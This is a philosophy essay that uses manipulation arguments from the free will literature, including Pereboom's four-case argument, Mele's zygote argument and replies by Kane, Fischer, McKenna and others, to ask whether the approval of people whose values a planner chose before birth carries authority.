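# Manipulation arguments from the free will debate and the approval of designed future populations

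## People whose values were chosen before they existed

Manipulation arguments in the philosophy of free will begin with a person whose values or decisions somebody else has engineered, and compare that person with everyone else, whose values also have causes they did not choose. Philosophers have mostly used the comparison to argue about moral responsibility, but it also bears on a question about future populations. If someone chose the values of people who do not yet exist so that they would like the world waiting for them, how much would their approval count? No one can choose people's values this way today, but advanced AI might make it possible if it let someone predict which adults a given start in life will produce.

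Comparing two imaginary settlements makes the question easier to handle. In the designed settlement, a planner, who may be a human or an AI system, wants 10,000 people to live under an administration they will be unable to change. Before any of them exist, the planner works out which genomes and early surroundings will produce adults who approve of living this way, and brings those people into existence rather than others. After that, the planner does not interfere with their minds. In the unplanned settlement, natural selection and an upbringing that nobody steered towards this result have produced 10,000 people who match the designed ones person for person. They have the same temperaments, beliefs about the administration, and ability to follow an argument and drop an opinion that turns out to be false. They also live under an identical administration and approve of it.

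Suppose a woman in each settlement says she is content because the streets are safe, the clinics work, and politics never interested her much. Both mean the same thing by these words. Does the designed woman's approval count for less because someone intended her to give it? The example holds psychology fixed to isolate this question. If the designed residents were duller than their counterparts, or panicked at the thought of an election, a critic could object to those traits without appealing to the planner's role.

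Nobody chooses the causes of their first values, because a child would already need some values to choose with. The woman in the unplanned settlement therefore had no more say over what she would come to care about than her designed double had. This is the symmetry challenge, and it is a difficulty for the many people who will feel that the designed woman's approval is tainted. If having no say spoils approval, it spoils everyone's. Anyone who wants to discount only the designed woman's approval has to name something that the planner's involvement adds, and explain why it weakens her approval and not merely the planner's reputation.

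### Determinism, responsibility and design

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that free will and moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that they cannot. Neither view requires determinism to be true. Manipulation arguments mainly challenge compatibilists, who accept that a person can be free even if causes outside her control settled everything she does. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) sets out the usual argument: a manipulated person is not responsible, no relevant difference separates her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and so the ordinary person is not responsible. The settlements can raise the same question without full determinism. It is enough that a planner can foresee that nearly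 everyone will approve.

A person is morally responsible for an act if they can deserve praise or blame for it. Levy (2024) writes in *Free Will* that philosophers typically understand free will as whatever control a person needs for moral responsibility. Autonomy is self-government, or living by values that count as one's own. Philosophers have long disputed what makes a value one's own, but a person could plausibly have autonomy or responsibility without the other. De Marco and Cyr report that the philosopher John Martin Fischer has suggested that people who recoil from cases of manipulation are noticing a loss of autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. Autonomy is the more pressing concern for the settlements, since hardly anyone would want to blame the residents for being content.

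Mid-life manipulation changes the values a person already has. Alfred Mele, whose examples have shaped much of this literature, describes Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing and who once worked to rid himself of his qualms about cruelty. Sally wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him. Many readers hold Chuck responsible for his murders but not Sally for killing her neighbour.

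Original design fixes a person's values or acts by choosing how that person comes into existence. In Mele's zygote argument, for example, a goddess makes a fertilised egg to bring about one event far in the future. This differs greatly from Sally's case, in which the psychologists destroyed values she already had, and her friends could complain on behalf of the woman she was the day before. A designed resident never had other values to lose, so she looks less like a victim, but she also has no earlier standpoint from which she might have objected.

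Blind causes are those that no agent directs at the result, such as natural selection or unplanned cultural change. Real upbringing mixes blind and directed causes, because parents and teachers aim at results and sometimes get them, so the unplanned settlement is a purer case of blind causation than any actual town.

This differs considerably from what people usually mean by manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes the "global" manipulation discussed in the free will literature from ordinary manipulation, the tactics people use on one another in daily life, and adds that few writers have explored how the two are related.

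### What "authority" can mean

The claim that the designed residents' approval lacks authority can mean three things, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

Evidential authority is the weight someone's approval has as evidence that the thing approved is good. If forty earlier guests liked a guesthouse, a traveller has evidence that the beds and breakfast are good. That evidence is stronger if the guests were strangers to the owner than if they were the owner's cousins. A visitor wondering whether to copy the settlement's administration back home wants approval that carries this evidential weight.

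Personal authority is a person's claim to have others respect their choices about their own life. For example, if an adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, his doctors must not give him one, even if they think the doctrine is false and know that he believes it because his parents raised him to. His refusal binds them without giving them any reason to think that transfusions are bad.

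Justifying consent is approval that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who approves. A surgeon who opens a patient's abdomen commits an assault unless the patient has agreed, and the agreement doesn't count if the surgeon first slipped the patient a drug that makes people agreeable. Giving 10,000 people no say over who governs them would ordinarily wrong them. The planner cannot justify doing so by citing their approval, because the planner arranged that approval and it came only after they had been denied a say.

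A designed resident could have full personal authority over her work, marriage and medical care even if her praise for the administration gave an outsider almost no reason to admire it. Whether her approval "counts for less" depends on what someone uses it for.

### Huxley, Skinner and Kane

Novelists wrote about this subject before the current philosophical debate began. In *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley imagined a World State that grows embryos in bottles, sorts them into castes, teaches them in their sleep to prefer their own caste, and gives the adults a pleasure drug. In *Brave New World Revisited*, he counted among the novel's ingredients the abolition of free will by conditioning and a servitude made acceptable by regular doses of happiness. He had also come to think that, in the long run, rulers control people better by rewarding behaviour they want than by punishing behaviour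 they don't. This was part of the reason he thought the future was more likely to resemble his novel than George Orwell's *1984*.

The novel is an unclear test of the symmetry challenge because it combines original design with later interventions. The State designs people in bottles, but it also conditions existing children with sleep lessons and gives adults the drug every day. It deliberately stunts the lower castes too. A reader's horror could be a response to any of these, and the designed settlement has no drug and no stunting.

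The American behaviourist B. F. Skinner took the planner's side. In his 1948 novel *Walden Two*, Frazier, the founder of a rural community, shows a group of sceptical visitors around. Frazier thinks society has always tried to shape conduct but has done it badly, because it relied on revelations about good behaviour rather than experiment. His planners wrote a code of conduct, kept it open to revision as results came in, and trained children in the emotions that would make the code easy to follow. Castle, a visiting philosopher, objects that such control lessens freedom and the value of human life. According to the SparkNotes study guide, Frazier answers that external forces, some of them hidden or accidental, have always controlled people, and that a society which governs by reward rather than punishment is the freest there is.

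Skinner made the same point outside fiction. Gerald Dworkin opens his chapter *Behavior control and design* (1988) with Skinner's complaint about the critics of *Walden Two*. Skinner thought that if they had found such a society in some remote part of the world, they would have praised it as a model for everyone, provided it had developed by natural cultural evolution. In his view, their only objection was that somebody "planned it that way". This applies the symmetry challenge to a whole society, and Skinner's remote community is almost the same as the unplanned settlement.

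Skinner concluded that if accident is already forming people, someone competent should take over. *Time* magazine's 1971 article *Skinner's utopia* summarized his book *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* as claiming that society can no longer allow freedom and must replace it with control over conduct and culture. His conclusion does not follow from the symmetry between accidental and deliberate upbringing alone. A person can agree that values have no special dignity because they came from an accidental upbringing, and still refuse to give anyone the job of choosing other people's values.

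B. F. Skinner wrote that the feeling of freedom goes with doing the things one wants to do, and then asked, "But why does he want to do them?" (reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 16*, 2020). Robert Kane, an American philosopher who opposed Skinner's view, pressed much the same question. Kane was a libertarian about free will, meaning an incompatibilist who believes that people sometimes act freely. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) notes that Kane's version of the manipulation argument uses the citizens of Walden Two where other writers use evil neuroscientists.

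Kane calls what Frazier does covert non-constraining control. A jailer or a gunman constrains people by getting his way against their wills, whereas a non-constraining controller arranges beforehand for people to want only what he has planned for them to want, and then lets them do as they please. The control is covert when they are unaware of it. Control in the designed settlement need not be covert, since the planner could leave every resident a full account of the project to read at eighteen. If the residents read it and went on approving, the planner would still have arranged their approval, even though they now knew about it.

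Kane aimed the idea at compatibilists such as Harry Frankfurt, for whom freedom depends on a hierarchy of desires. Roughly, a person acts freely when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. In *The Significance of Free Will by Robert Kane*, a review of Kane's 1996 book, Fischer (2000) explains that this is not enough to deal with covert control, because a controller can install the higher desires along with the lower ones. A planner could design a resident both to like the administration and to be glad that she is the sort of person who likes it.

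Kane gave compatibilists two possible replies. They can accept that covert control by another agent takes away no freedom worth wanting (the "hard-line" reply), or they can hold that control by purposeful agents is objectionable while determination by natural causes is not (the "soft-line" reply). These labels, now standard for replies to manipulation arguments, go back to this passage. Kane thought the soft-line reply was hopeless. He argued that if the causation is of the same sort, whether an agent started the causal chain can make no difference to a person's freedom.

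Kane's own solution was to give up determinism. In *Free Will*, a later essay, he requires that a person be responsible, at least in part, for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive of what she does. If she acts from her character, she must have helped form that character through earlier acts. This threatens an endless regress, which Kane stops with what he calls self-forming actions, choices made when a person is torn between motives and nothing in the past determines which one she acts on. He argues that chance elsewhere would not be enough. He imagines a world in which God has set everyone's motives in advance but arms still twitch at random, so that an assassin may miss the prime minister and hit an aide. People in that world can do otherwise by accident, but they cannot *will* otherwise.

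On Kane's account, what matters is whether the designed residents have ever made self-forming choices, and having a planner does not by itself make them worse off than their doubles. But the planner has a motive to prevent such choices about the administration, because a resident who could decide for herself whether to care about self-rule might decide to care about it. A planner who wants to be more certain of everyone's approval must therefore leave the residents less of the freedom Kane describes.

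Fischer, who is sympathetic to compatibilism, also thinks that compatibilists should not try to separate causation by an agent from the same sort of causation by nature, a strategy he says "has no future". But he objects that Kane has overlooked differences among sorts of causation. When a hidden neurologist manipulates a person's brain, the process that leads to her choice no longer responds properly to reasons, and the same would be true if a freak of nature had had the same effect on her brain. Ordinary causes, even deterministic ones, can leave that responsiveness intact.

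This reply works well for the neurologist case but helps less with the settlements. By stipulation, the designed residents weigh reasons exactly as well as the unplanned ones do, so a test of responsiveness alone gives the same result for both groups. Fischer and Mark Ravizza also require that the process behind a choice be the person's own, a condition they added with certain manipulation cases in mind. It is much harder to say whether a designed resident could meet that condition.

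Walden Two is an imperfect test case for the dispute between Kane and Fischer, because Frazier's staff train the children for years and a compatibilist can always suspect that the training damaged their judgement. Pereboom's four-case argument and Mele's zygote argument remove that suspicion by describing agents who meet the conditions compatibilists have proposed for acting freely.

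## Pereboom's four-case argument

In each of the four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. Only the origin of his selfishness changes, from neuroscientists who interfere with his brain to ordinary heredity and upbringing. Derk Pereboom, the American philosopher who devised the cases, argues that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists interfere, and that nothing in the later cases could make him responsible. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, traces the argument to Pereboom's 1995 article "Determinism al Dente" and treats the version in his book *Living without Free Will* (2001) as the standard one. Pereboom revised that version in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014).

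In Pereboom's sense, a wrongdoer is responsible only if she deserves blame just because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her would do any good. He calls this basic desert, and he doubts that anyone has ever had the free will it requires. According to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he thinks we may still ask wrongdoers to explain themselves, press them to change, and protect ourselves from them, so saying that Plum is not responsible does not mean that anyone should let him go.

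### The four cases of Professor Plum

Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the best-known compatibilist conditions for acting freely. Plum acts in character, as David Hume required, and no irresistible desire drives him, as A. J. Ayer required. He wants to kill White and wants that desire to move him, which meets Frankfurt's condition. He responds to reasons as Fischer and Ravizza require, since he would have decided differently in some situations where the selfish reasons were different. He can understand moral reasons and regulate his conduct by them, as R. Jay Wallace requires, and he usually does so when he has little to gain by ignoring them. If Plum is still not responsible, these conditions are not enough for responsibility, even together.

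In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. In the 2014 version, they press a button just before he starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that as a result he will decide to kill White and will want to decide that way. He would not have killed her if they had not pressed the button. In the 2001 version, the neuroscientists had created Plum, and they worked a series of buttons while "directly producing his every state from moment to moment". They used "radio-like" technology, but a 2024 restatement, which De Marco and Cyr quote, uses optogenetics, which controls brain cells with light.

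In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life and then leave him alone. They make him reason selfishly often, though not always, and intend this to lead him to kill White in his present circumstances. Pereboom thinks it would be unprincipled to hold Plum responsible merely because the neuroscientists acted forty years before the killing rather than a few seconds before. In the 2001 version of the case, the neuroscientists also create Plum, whereas in the 2014 version he is an ordinary human being apart from the programming.

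Case 3 has no neuroscientists. Plum grows up in a community that encourages self-interest and violence more strongly than ours does, although it also teaches morality. This training forms his way of reasoning before he is old enough to resist or change it. The 2001 version specifies rigorous training at home as well as in the community. Demetriou reads Pereboom as expecting most people to hold this Plum responsible if they consider Case 3 by itself. Pereboom then challenges them to say how he differs from the Plum of Case 2.

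In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing and nobody has tampered with him. But the universe is deterministic, so causes from before his birth settle his decision to kill White. In the 2001 version, "physicalist determinism" is true, which is roughly the view that physical facts and laws determine everything that happens. The 2014 version drops the term and adds the stipulation that exactly the same process takes place in Plum's brain in all four cases. A compatibilist therefore cannot explain a difference in responsibility by supposing that Plum reasons better in Case 4.

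The move from Case 3 to Case 4 is the most open to objection, because it removes every other agent who shaped Plum. Pereboom replies that Plum would be no more responsible in Cases 1 and 2 if a machine that nobody designed had replaced the neuroscientists.

### Inference to the best explanation

The usual two-premise manipulation argument needs only one case. Pereboom's middle cases support its second premise, that no relevant difference separates the manipulated person from an ordinary determined one, by dividing the move between them into smaller steps that are harder to reject. Pereboom also argues that the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in Cases 1 to 3 is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision. The same is true in Case 4, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible there either.

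Pereboom's explanation of Plum's innocence gives him a stronger conclusion than the two-premise argument does. Suppose that nobody could be morally responsible in any universe, deterministic or not. The two-premise argument could still have true premises and a true conclusion, but determinism would not be the reason ordinary people lack responsibility. If Pereboom's explanation is right, determinism itself takes responsibility away. The explanation also gives his opponents another way to object, because they can explain Plum's innocence differently.

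Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, thinks Pereboom doesn't need the inference. If no two neighbouring cases differ in a relevant way, Plum's lack of responsibility in Case 1 already carries over to Case 4. Matheson suspects that Pereboom added the explanation because of a worry he attributes to the philosopher William Lycan, that what people object to in such cases is one person being another's puppet. If that produces the reaction to Case 1, there is no obvious reason to extend that reaction to a case with no puppeteer. Matheson therefore treats the undesigned machine as a pivotal, unacknowledged fifth case.

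Cases without determinism raise a different difficulty. De Marco and Cyr describe variations in which the manipulated person has a small chance of passing out just before the decision. Plum's decision would then no longer be inevitable, yet he seems no more responsible than before. Pereboom could adjust his explanation slightly to handle this, since a chance of fainting gives Plum no extra control over what he decides.

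The case of Paru, adapted from one of Mele's examples, is harder for Pereboom to accommodate. Paru is kind until manipulators give her a killer's values overnight, much as psychologists did to Sweet Sally. The next day it is undetermined whether she will kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other, or fall unconscious, and she chooses to kill one. If Paru is not responsible, determinism cannot be the reason. But the manipulators also destroyed her old values, which might explain why she seems not to be responsible. De Marco and Cyr know of only one such undetermined case involving original design, and they say it is difficult to construct one in which the designed person meets the usual libertarian conditions yet seems not to be responsible. So these examples count for less against Pereboom's account of Case 2 than against his account of Case 1.

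### Hard-line and soft-line replies

Michael McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, defines Kane's hard-line reply as rejecting the first premise, that the manipulated person is not responsible, and his soft-line reply as rejecting the second.

In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports that Fischer excuses the Plum of Case 1 but holds the Plum of Case 2 responsible. Fischer relies on a condition that he and Ravizza added to responsiveness to reasons, which is that the process behind a person's choices must be his own. He thinks direct and immediate intervention can prevent the process from being Plum's own, whereas design confined to the start of life need not. Pereboom concedes that he had neglected this condition in favour of responsiveness to reasons.

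McKenna advises compatibilists not to rely on the soft-line reply. They can usually find some condition that a manipulated person fails to meet, but an incompatibilist can then rewrite the case so that he meets it. This could go on until the manipulated person has everything relevant in common with an ordinary person except how he came to be that way. A compatibilist could stop it only by showing that the causes behind free action cannot be reproduced artificially, and McKenna sees no convincing reason to believe that. He would rather repair any minor defects in Pereboom's cases at the outset and argue directly that Plum is responsible.

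### McKenna's reversal and Pereboom's answer

McKenna does this by going through the cases backwards. In Case 4, Plum is as complicated as anyone we might meet. He can feel remorse, pride or mixed feelings about killing White, and he resents people who wrong him. McKenna claims only that an open-minded person should begin by thinking that this Plum may be responsible, since assuming that he is responsible would beg the question against Pereboom. Pereboom himself says that no relevant difference separates any case from the next. If so, an open-minded person should also think that Plum may be responsible in Case 1.

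Pereboom replied that this confuses two ways of being undecided. A confirmed agnostic has decided that the question about Case 4 cannot be settled. A neutral inquirer has no settled belief either, but is open to anything that might clarify the matter. Pereboom thinks only the neutral inquirer's attitude is a reasonable place to start. He argues that manipulation cases may then clarify the matter, because our intuitions about them are clearer. Someone unsure about Case 4 could consider Case 1, judge that Plum is not responsible there, and use that judgement to settle Case 4.

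McKenna accepts the distinction and admits that Cases 1 and 2 count somewhat in Pereboom's favour. He denies that they should settle the matter, because a neutral inquirer can also learn from cases that point the other way. He gives the example of Ann, whose childhood was overshadowed by a parent's long death during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She came to believe that people should live life to the full. She did not choose the experience that gave her this value, but she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for what she does because of it. McKenna also uses examples from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, such as religious conversion and the birth of a child, which can drastically change people's values without their planning it.

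Mele objects that such changes preserve freedom only when people can freely accept or reject them. McKenna thinks this isn't true of many actual lives. Pereboom says we can admire what Ann has made of her life without holding her responsible in his sense, but he admits that his view conflicts with the common reaction to people like her.

McKenna thinks reactions to people like Ann should count for more than reactions to outlandish cases. De Marco and Cyr report that he had earlier argued that our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices and will be indecisive in very different surroundings. This is a good reason to be less confident about Case 1, but it doesn't show that Plum is responsible there. McKenna's reversal works against someone who treats Pereboom's argument as decisive, but much less well against someone who thinks the argument only makes incompatibilism more probable.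 Ann also has no manipulator, so someone who thinks manipulators matter in themselves can hold her responsible and excuse Plum.

### Deciding from Plum's point of view

The philosopher Sofia Jeppsson also takes the hard line, but McKenna's reversal stops working for her at Case 2. A brief description of a programmed man still makes her think that he cannot be responsible. Fiction affects her differently. The Doctor in the television series *Star Trek: Voyager* is a hologram who worries that he deserves no credit for saving a man's life, because he was following his program. Jeppsson thinks he does deserve credit. She suggests that viewers come to see his choices from his point of view, where his reasons matter more than his programming.

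Jeppsson argues that this is the right way to look at him, and at Plum. Suppose Plum is White's heir and needs money now. He knows that neuroscientists programmed him, but not what they programmed him to do, so the knowledge can't help him choose between killing her and leaving her alone. If he decides to do nothing because any decision would be a sham, his program will have produced that decision too. So he has to set the programming aside and weigh the money against the wrongness of murder. Jeppsson adds, more controversially, that when we hold other people responsible, we should put ourselves in their position and therefore set the programming aside as well.

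Her account of Plum's deliberation is persuasive, but the further step is open to doubt. A fact can be useless to someone making a decision and still affect whether he deserves blame for the decision.

A manipulator could control a woman's body instead of her mind. He might secretly cut the connection between her brain and her arm, then move the arm according to his own plan. If she decided to shoot someone and by coincidence he made her arm fire the gun at that moment, everything would seem normal to her, yet it would plainly matter that he was moving the arm. Jeppsson could answer that the woman would have reason to take him into account if she knew about him, because her decisions would no longer affect what her arm does. Plum's decision does affect what he does, since the programming works through his deliberation. I think this would be a good answer, but it relies on how the manipulation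 works and not just on how things look to the person deciding.

### Does Plum act at all in Case 1?

Several critics think that the intervention in Case 1 destroys Plum's agency, his capacity to do things intentionally. If so, he isn't responsible for the killing because he didn't really do anything. Compatibilists can say this without giving up their view.

Demetriou argues that the 2001 version of Case 1 is ambiguous. The neuroscientists produce Plum's every state, yet Plum supposedly regulates his own behaviour, which requires him to have some control over those states. If he has enough control to govern himself despite the neuroscientists, their interference seems harmless and a compatibilist can hold him responsible. If they have taken that control from him, he no longer meets the compatibilist conditions for responsibility, and a compatibilist can excuse him without excusing ordinary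 people. Demetriou then argues that every plausible reading of the case involves manipulation that undermines Plum's agency.

According to Matheson, this criticism led Pereboom to revise Case 1, and the revision weakened his argument. In the 2014 version, the neuroscientists only make Plum temporarily more selfish than usual. Pereboom argues that Plum still acts as an agent, since a person who hears that his team has lost may also become more selfish and still act as one. But we normally hold that person responsible for what he does in his bad mood, so the comparison may also make us readier to blame Plum. Matheson prefers the 2001 version, and points out that its neuroscientists control Plum often but not constantly. He argues that one coherent reading on which Plum acts without being responsible would be enough to answer Demetriou.

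Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, also attacks the revised version. He begins with Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally, because the desire caused it in the wrong way.

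Buckareff argues that Plum's decision about White is not an exercise of Plum's agency, because the neuroscientists guide the process that produces it. He compares Plum to a man imagined by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads the man's intentions and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he intended, but whether it does is up to the neurophysiologist. Similarly, Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the neuroscientists make sure that he makes it up their way. In both examples, the intention leads to the result by way of somebody else's will. In Case 4 nobody else intervenes, and Plum guides his own deliberation even though determinism is true. Buckareff adds that the neuroscientists would undermine Plum's agency even if they only made the decision more likely, which suggests to him that determinism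 is not the problem.

He also considers a person with brain damage who can make decisions only with the help of an implant. The implant does not take away the person's agency, because it serves the person's own goals, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists use Plum to serve theirs. He rejects the comparison with the sports fan for a similar reason. The fan is responding to news about the world, and nobody is using the news to guide him to a particular decision.

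Buckareff's argument is stronger against the neuroscientists in Pereboom's 2001 version than against those in his 2014 version. Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes after the man has formed his intention and controls whether he acts on it. In the 2014 version, the neuroscientists press their button before Plum begins to reason, and his own brain is then supposed to carry out the reasoning in the normal way. Buckareff can reply that they still intended the result and made sure of it. But so did the neuroscientists who programmed Plum as a baby, and Buckareff does not claim that they destroyed his agency. He needs to explain why manipulation with the same intention destroys agency when it happens a few seconds before a decision but not when it happens decades earlier.

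### Where the designed residents fit

The designed residents mostly resemble Plum in Case 2, because their planner also left their minds alone after the start. The planner's choice of their early surroundings partly resembles Case 3, because a child has no more control over a chosen upbringing than Plum had over his community's training. The 2001 version of Case 2 is closer to the settlement in one respect, because its neuroscientists created Plum as well as programming him. The unplanned residents resemble Plum in Case 4, except that their world need not be fully deterministic.

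No one guides a resident's thoughts while she considers whether she likes the administration of the designed settlement, so she does not have the problem that Demetriou and Buckareff find in Case 1. Someone who objects to her approval therefore cannot rely on people's horror at direct control of a brain. But even if her defenders show that Case 1 is defective, they still have to answer Case 2. Buckareff concedes that Pereboom might be able to restart the argument there, and says he is unsure how best to reply to such cases, but he suspects that much of the argument's appeal comes from Case 1.

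If he is right, Case 2 has to be persuasive without help from Case 1. Philosophers disagree about whether it is. Fischer holds the programmed Plum responsible, and Jeppsson ends up agreeing with him, though at first she finds Plum's responsibility very hard to believe. De Marco and Cyr compare Case 2 with Mele's story of Ernie, whose designer also finishes her work before he can do anything.

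## Mele's zygote argument

### Diana and Ernie

Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the whole universe, and she deduces from them that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with a particular make-up, inside a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote in Mary from atoms. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks about what to do, judges that a certain act would be best, and does it for that reason, bringing about the event.

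Mele's Ernie meets the conditions a compatibilist could set for moral responsibility. He is mentally healthy, reasons reliably, and regularly exercises excellent self-control. Nobody has forced any relevant attitude on him, and any values he could not give up play no part in moving him to act. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns 2011) quotes the story from Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) and follows a change Mele soon made to it, so that Diana plans everything Ernie ever does instead of a single act. Without this change, a reader could excuse Ernie for that act and still hold him responsible for the rest of his life.

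Mele then argues as follows:

1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything he does, because of how his zygote came about in a deterministic universe.
2. Normal human zygotes in a deterministic universe have a different origin from Ernie's, but the difference does not matter to the freedom or responsibility of the people who grow from them.
3. So determinism precludes freedom and moral responsibility.

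Mele doesn't accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise. But he says the argument is a significant part of what keeps him from becoming a compatibilist.

Mele supports the second premise by imagining another deterministic universe, in which an identical zygote forms in Mary in the normal way and that Ernie lives exactly the same life. Neither Ernie has any say in what caused his zygote, what the rest of the universe was like at the time, or what the laws of nature are, so it is hard to see how one could be free and the other not. This comparison alone doesn't threaten compatibilism, since both men might be free. For the first premise, Mele relies mainly on readers' reactions to the story, though he mentions the philosopher Tomis Kapitan's comparison of Ernie to a robot whose designers have programmed its responses.

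Mele's two universes closely resemble the two settlements, but with one inhabitant each, and Ernie is a closer model for a designed resident than anyone in Pereboom's cases. Sweet Sally had kind values before the psychologists destroyed them, and even the programmed Plum of 2014 was already alive when the neuroscientists reached him, but Ernie has no earlier self to overwrite. Mele prefers to call the story original design because, strictly speaking, nobody can manipulate a person who does not yet exist. Kearns sees no problem with manipulating someone in advance, but he agrees that using the word "manipulation" makes no substantive difference.

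Compatibilists often explain what goes wrong in Sally's case as bypassing, meaning that her manipulators gave her values without engaging her own capacities to assess and control them. This explanation does not apply to Ernie. As De Marco and Cyr point out, Diana finishes her work before he is born, so she never bypasses capacities he already has. A compatibilist who excuses Sally because of bypassing must therefore treat Ernie like any other determined person. The same applies to the designed residents, whose planner also finishes before they can reason.

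One difference is that Diana wants a particular event to happen, whereas the planner cares about little besides what the designed people value. Diana needn't care what Ernie values as long as he acts at the right moment to bring the event about.

### Fischer's ordinary parents

In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer rejects the first premise. He begins with a couple, John and Mary, who use contraception but conceive Ernie anyway. Their universe is deterministic, and thirty years later Ernie performs his act while meeting every plausible compatibilist condition. Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible, though he admits that incompatibilists will disagree. He is much more confident that the failed contraception makes no difference to whether Ernie is responsible.

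Fischer then changes the story in small steps. John and Mary might have wanted a baby, or one with quite specific traits. They might have chosen when to have sex because they believed the timing would ensure that Ernie behaved in a certain way thirty years later, and they might have intended him to behave that way. Fischer thinks that none of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility, which depends on facts much closer to the act. He argues that if the parents' intentions don't affect it, the goddess's shouldn't either.

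A reader could object that John and Mary are only cranks who turn out to be right, whereas Diana *knows* what her zygote will do. Fischer's other example addresses this objection. Mary goes to a fertility centre that is short of zygotes. A random-number generator picks her rather than another patient, and a robot with no conscious states installs a zygote while she sleeps. That zygote becomes Ernie. Suppose instead that Diana slips into the centre and installs the same zygote herself, with full knowledge and detailed plans for his future. Fischer does not see how this could make Ernie any less responsible.

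Fischer calls the result a dialectical stalemate and doesn't claim that these stories prove compatibilism. Someone who begins with Diana will probably conclude that Ernie isn't responsible and can then extend that judgement to John and Mary's son, while someone who begins with John and Mary can reason in the opposite direction, much as McKenna did with Pereboom's cases. Fischer compares this with the dispute between a sceptic who begins with the possibility that we are brains in vats and an opponent who begins with everyday facts.

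Readers may also excuse Ernie because they blame Diana instead. De Marco and Cyr report that Mele checks for this by stipulating that Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible for what she does. If readers still excuse Ernie, blaming Diana cannot be the reason.

The stalemate is enough for Fischer. He believes he has independent reasons for compatibilism, so he only needs to show that Ernie's case gives him no strong reason to abandon it. Someone without such reasons, like Mele, is left undecided.

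### Does Diana's design do any work?

Kearns thinks the argument fails whether or not Ernie is free. If Ernie is not free, Diana's design either helps make him unfree or does not.

Suppose that determinism takes away Ernie's freedom only in combination with the design. Ordinary people in a deterministic universe have no designer, so they differ from Ernie in the respect that matters, and the second premise is false.

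Suppose instead that Diana's design would make Ernie unfree even without determinism. Kearns imagines an undetermined universe in which there is a small chance every few seconds that Ernie will become incapacitated. This never happens, and Ernie does everything Diana planned. Perhaps he is still unfree, because he is her tool. But Mele defended the second premise by pointing out that the laws and the past settle everything in both of his own universes, and that defense doesn't apply to Kearns's universe. So even if this Ernie is unfree, we would have no reason to think that ordinary determined people are unfree too.

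The remaining possibility is that the design does no work. In that case, Kearns says, we should be able to remove it or let it go wrong, and Ernie should still seem unfree. He gives four examples, all in deterministic universes:

- Diana miscalculates, and Ernie lives nothing like the life she planned.
- She makes him without planning or predicting what he will do.
- He fulfils her plan, but only because he discovers that she made him and is immensely grateful.
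- A slight error leads him to discover the plan, and he rebels and lives an entirely different life.

Kearns thinks that only a committed incompatibilist would call Ernie unfree in these cases. He even suggests that the rebel case might be the start of an argument *for* compatibilism, since people may well judge the rebel free even though determinism is true. This is Kearns's own estimate of how readers will react, but it is plausible, at least for the rebel.

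De Marco and Cyr summarize a related objection from the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin. Suppose we think Ernie isn't responsible because we see him as Diana's tool. If that is a good reason, he differs from ordinary people, and if it is a bad one, our reaction is not evidence of anything. Some compatibilists take the first option and hold that Diana's intention makes Ernie unfree.

Patrick Todd, who has defended the argument against both Fischer and Kearns, thinks a slight modification preserves its force. The obvious change is to drop the "because" from the first premise, since Kearns gets his dilemma by asking what that word refers to. Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, notes that Mele later dropped it and claimed only that Ernie is not responsible. A defender can then say that Diana's plan helps us notice that Ernie never had any freedom, rather than taking it away. Todd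 illustrates this by asking readers to think of the last person who seriously harmed or offended them, and then to imagine discovering that the act was the inevitable result of a plan somebody set in motion before that person was born. He says many people would find it hard to go on blaming the offender.

This defence avoids the contradiction Kearns finds when design and determinism work together. But it commits the defender to saying that the rebel is unfree too, because the past settled his rebellion as firmly as it settled the original Ernie's obedience. If readers don't see this, the defender has to say that they overlook determinism unless a successful plan draws their attention to it. Kearns can answer that the successful plan misleads them. Both sides agree on every fact in the stories, so more such stories are unlikely to show which side is right.

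### Todd's argument from reduced blame

Todd had earlier suggested that incompatibilists need only persuade people that Ernie deserves less blame, not that he deserves none. Todd built his argument around Pereboom's Case 2, but it works equally well for Ernie. As De Marco and Cyr set it out, if Ernie is less blameworthy than he would otherwise be, then determinism alone makes everyone less blameworthy. If determinism does that, compatibilism is false. Ernie *is* less blameworthy, so compatibilism is false.

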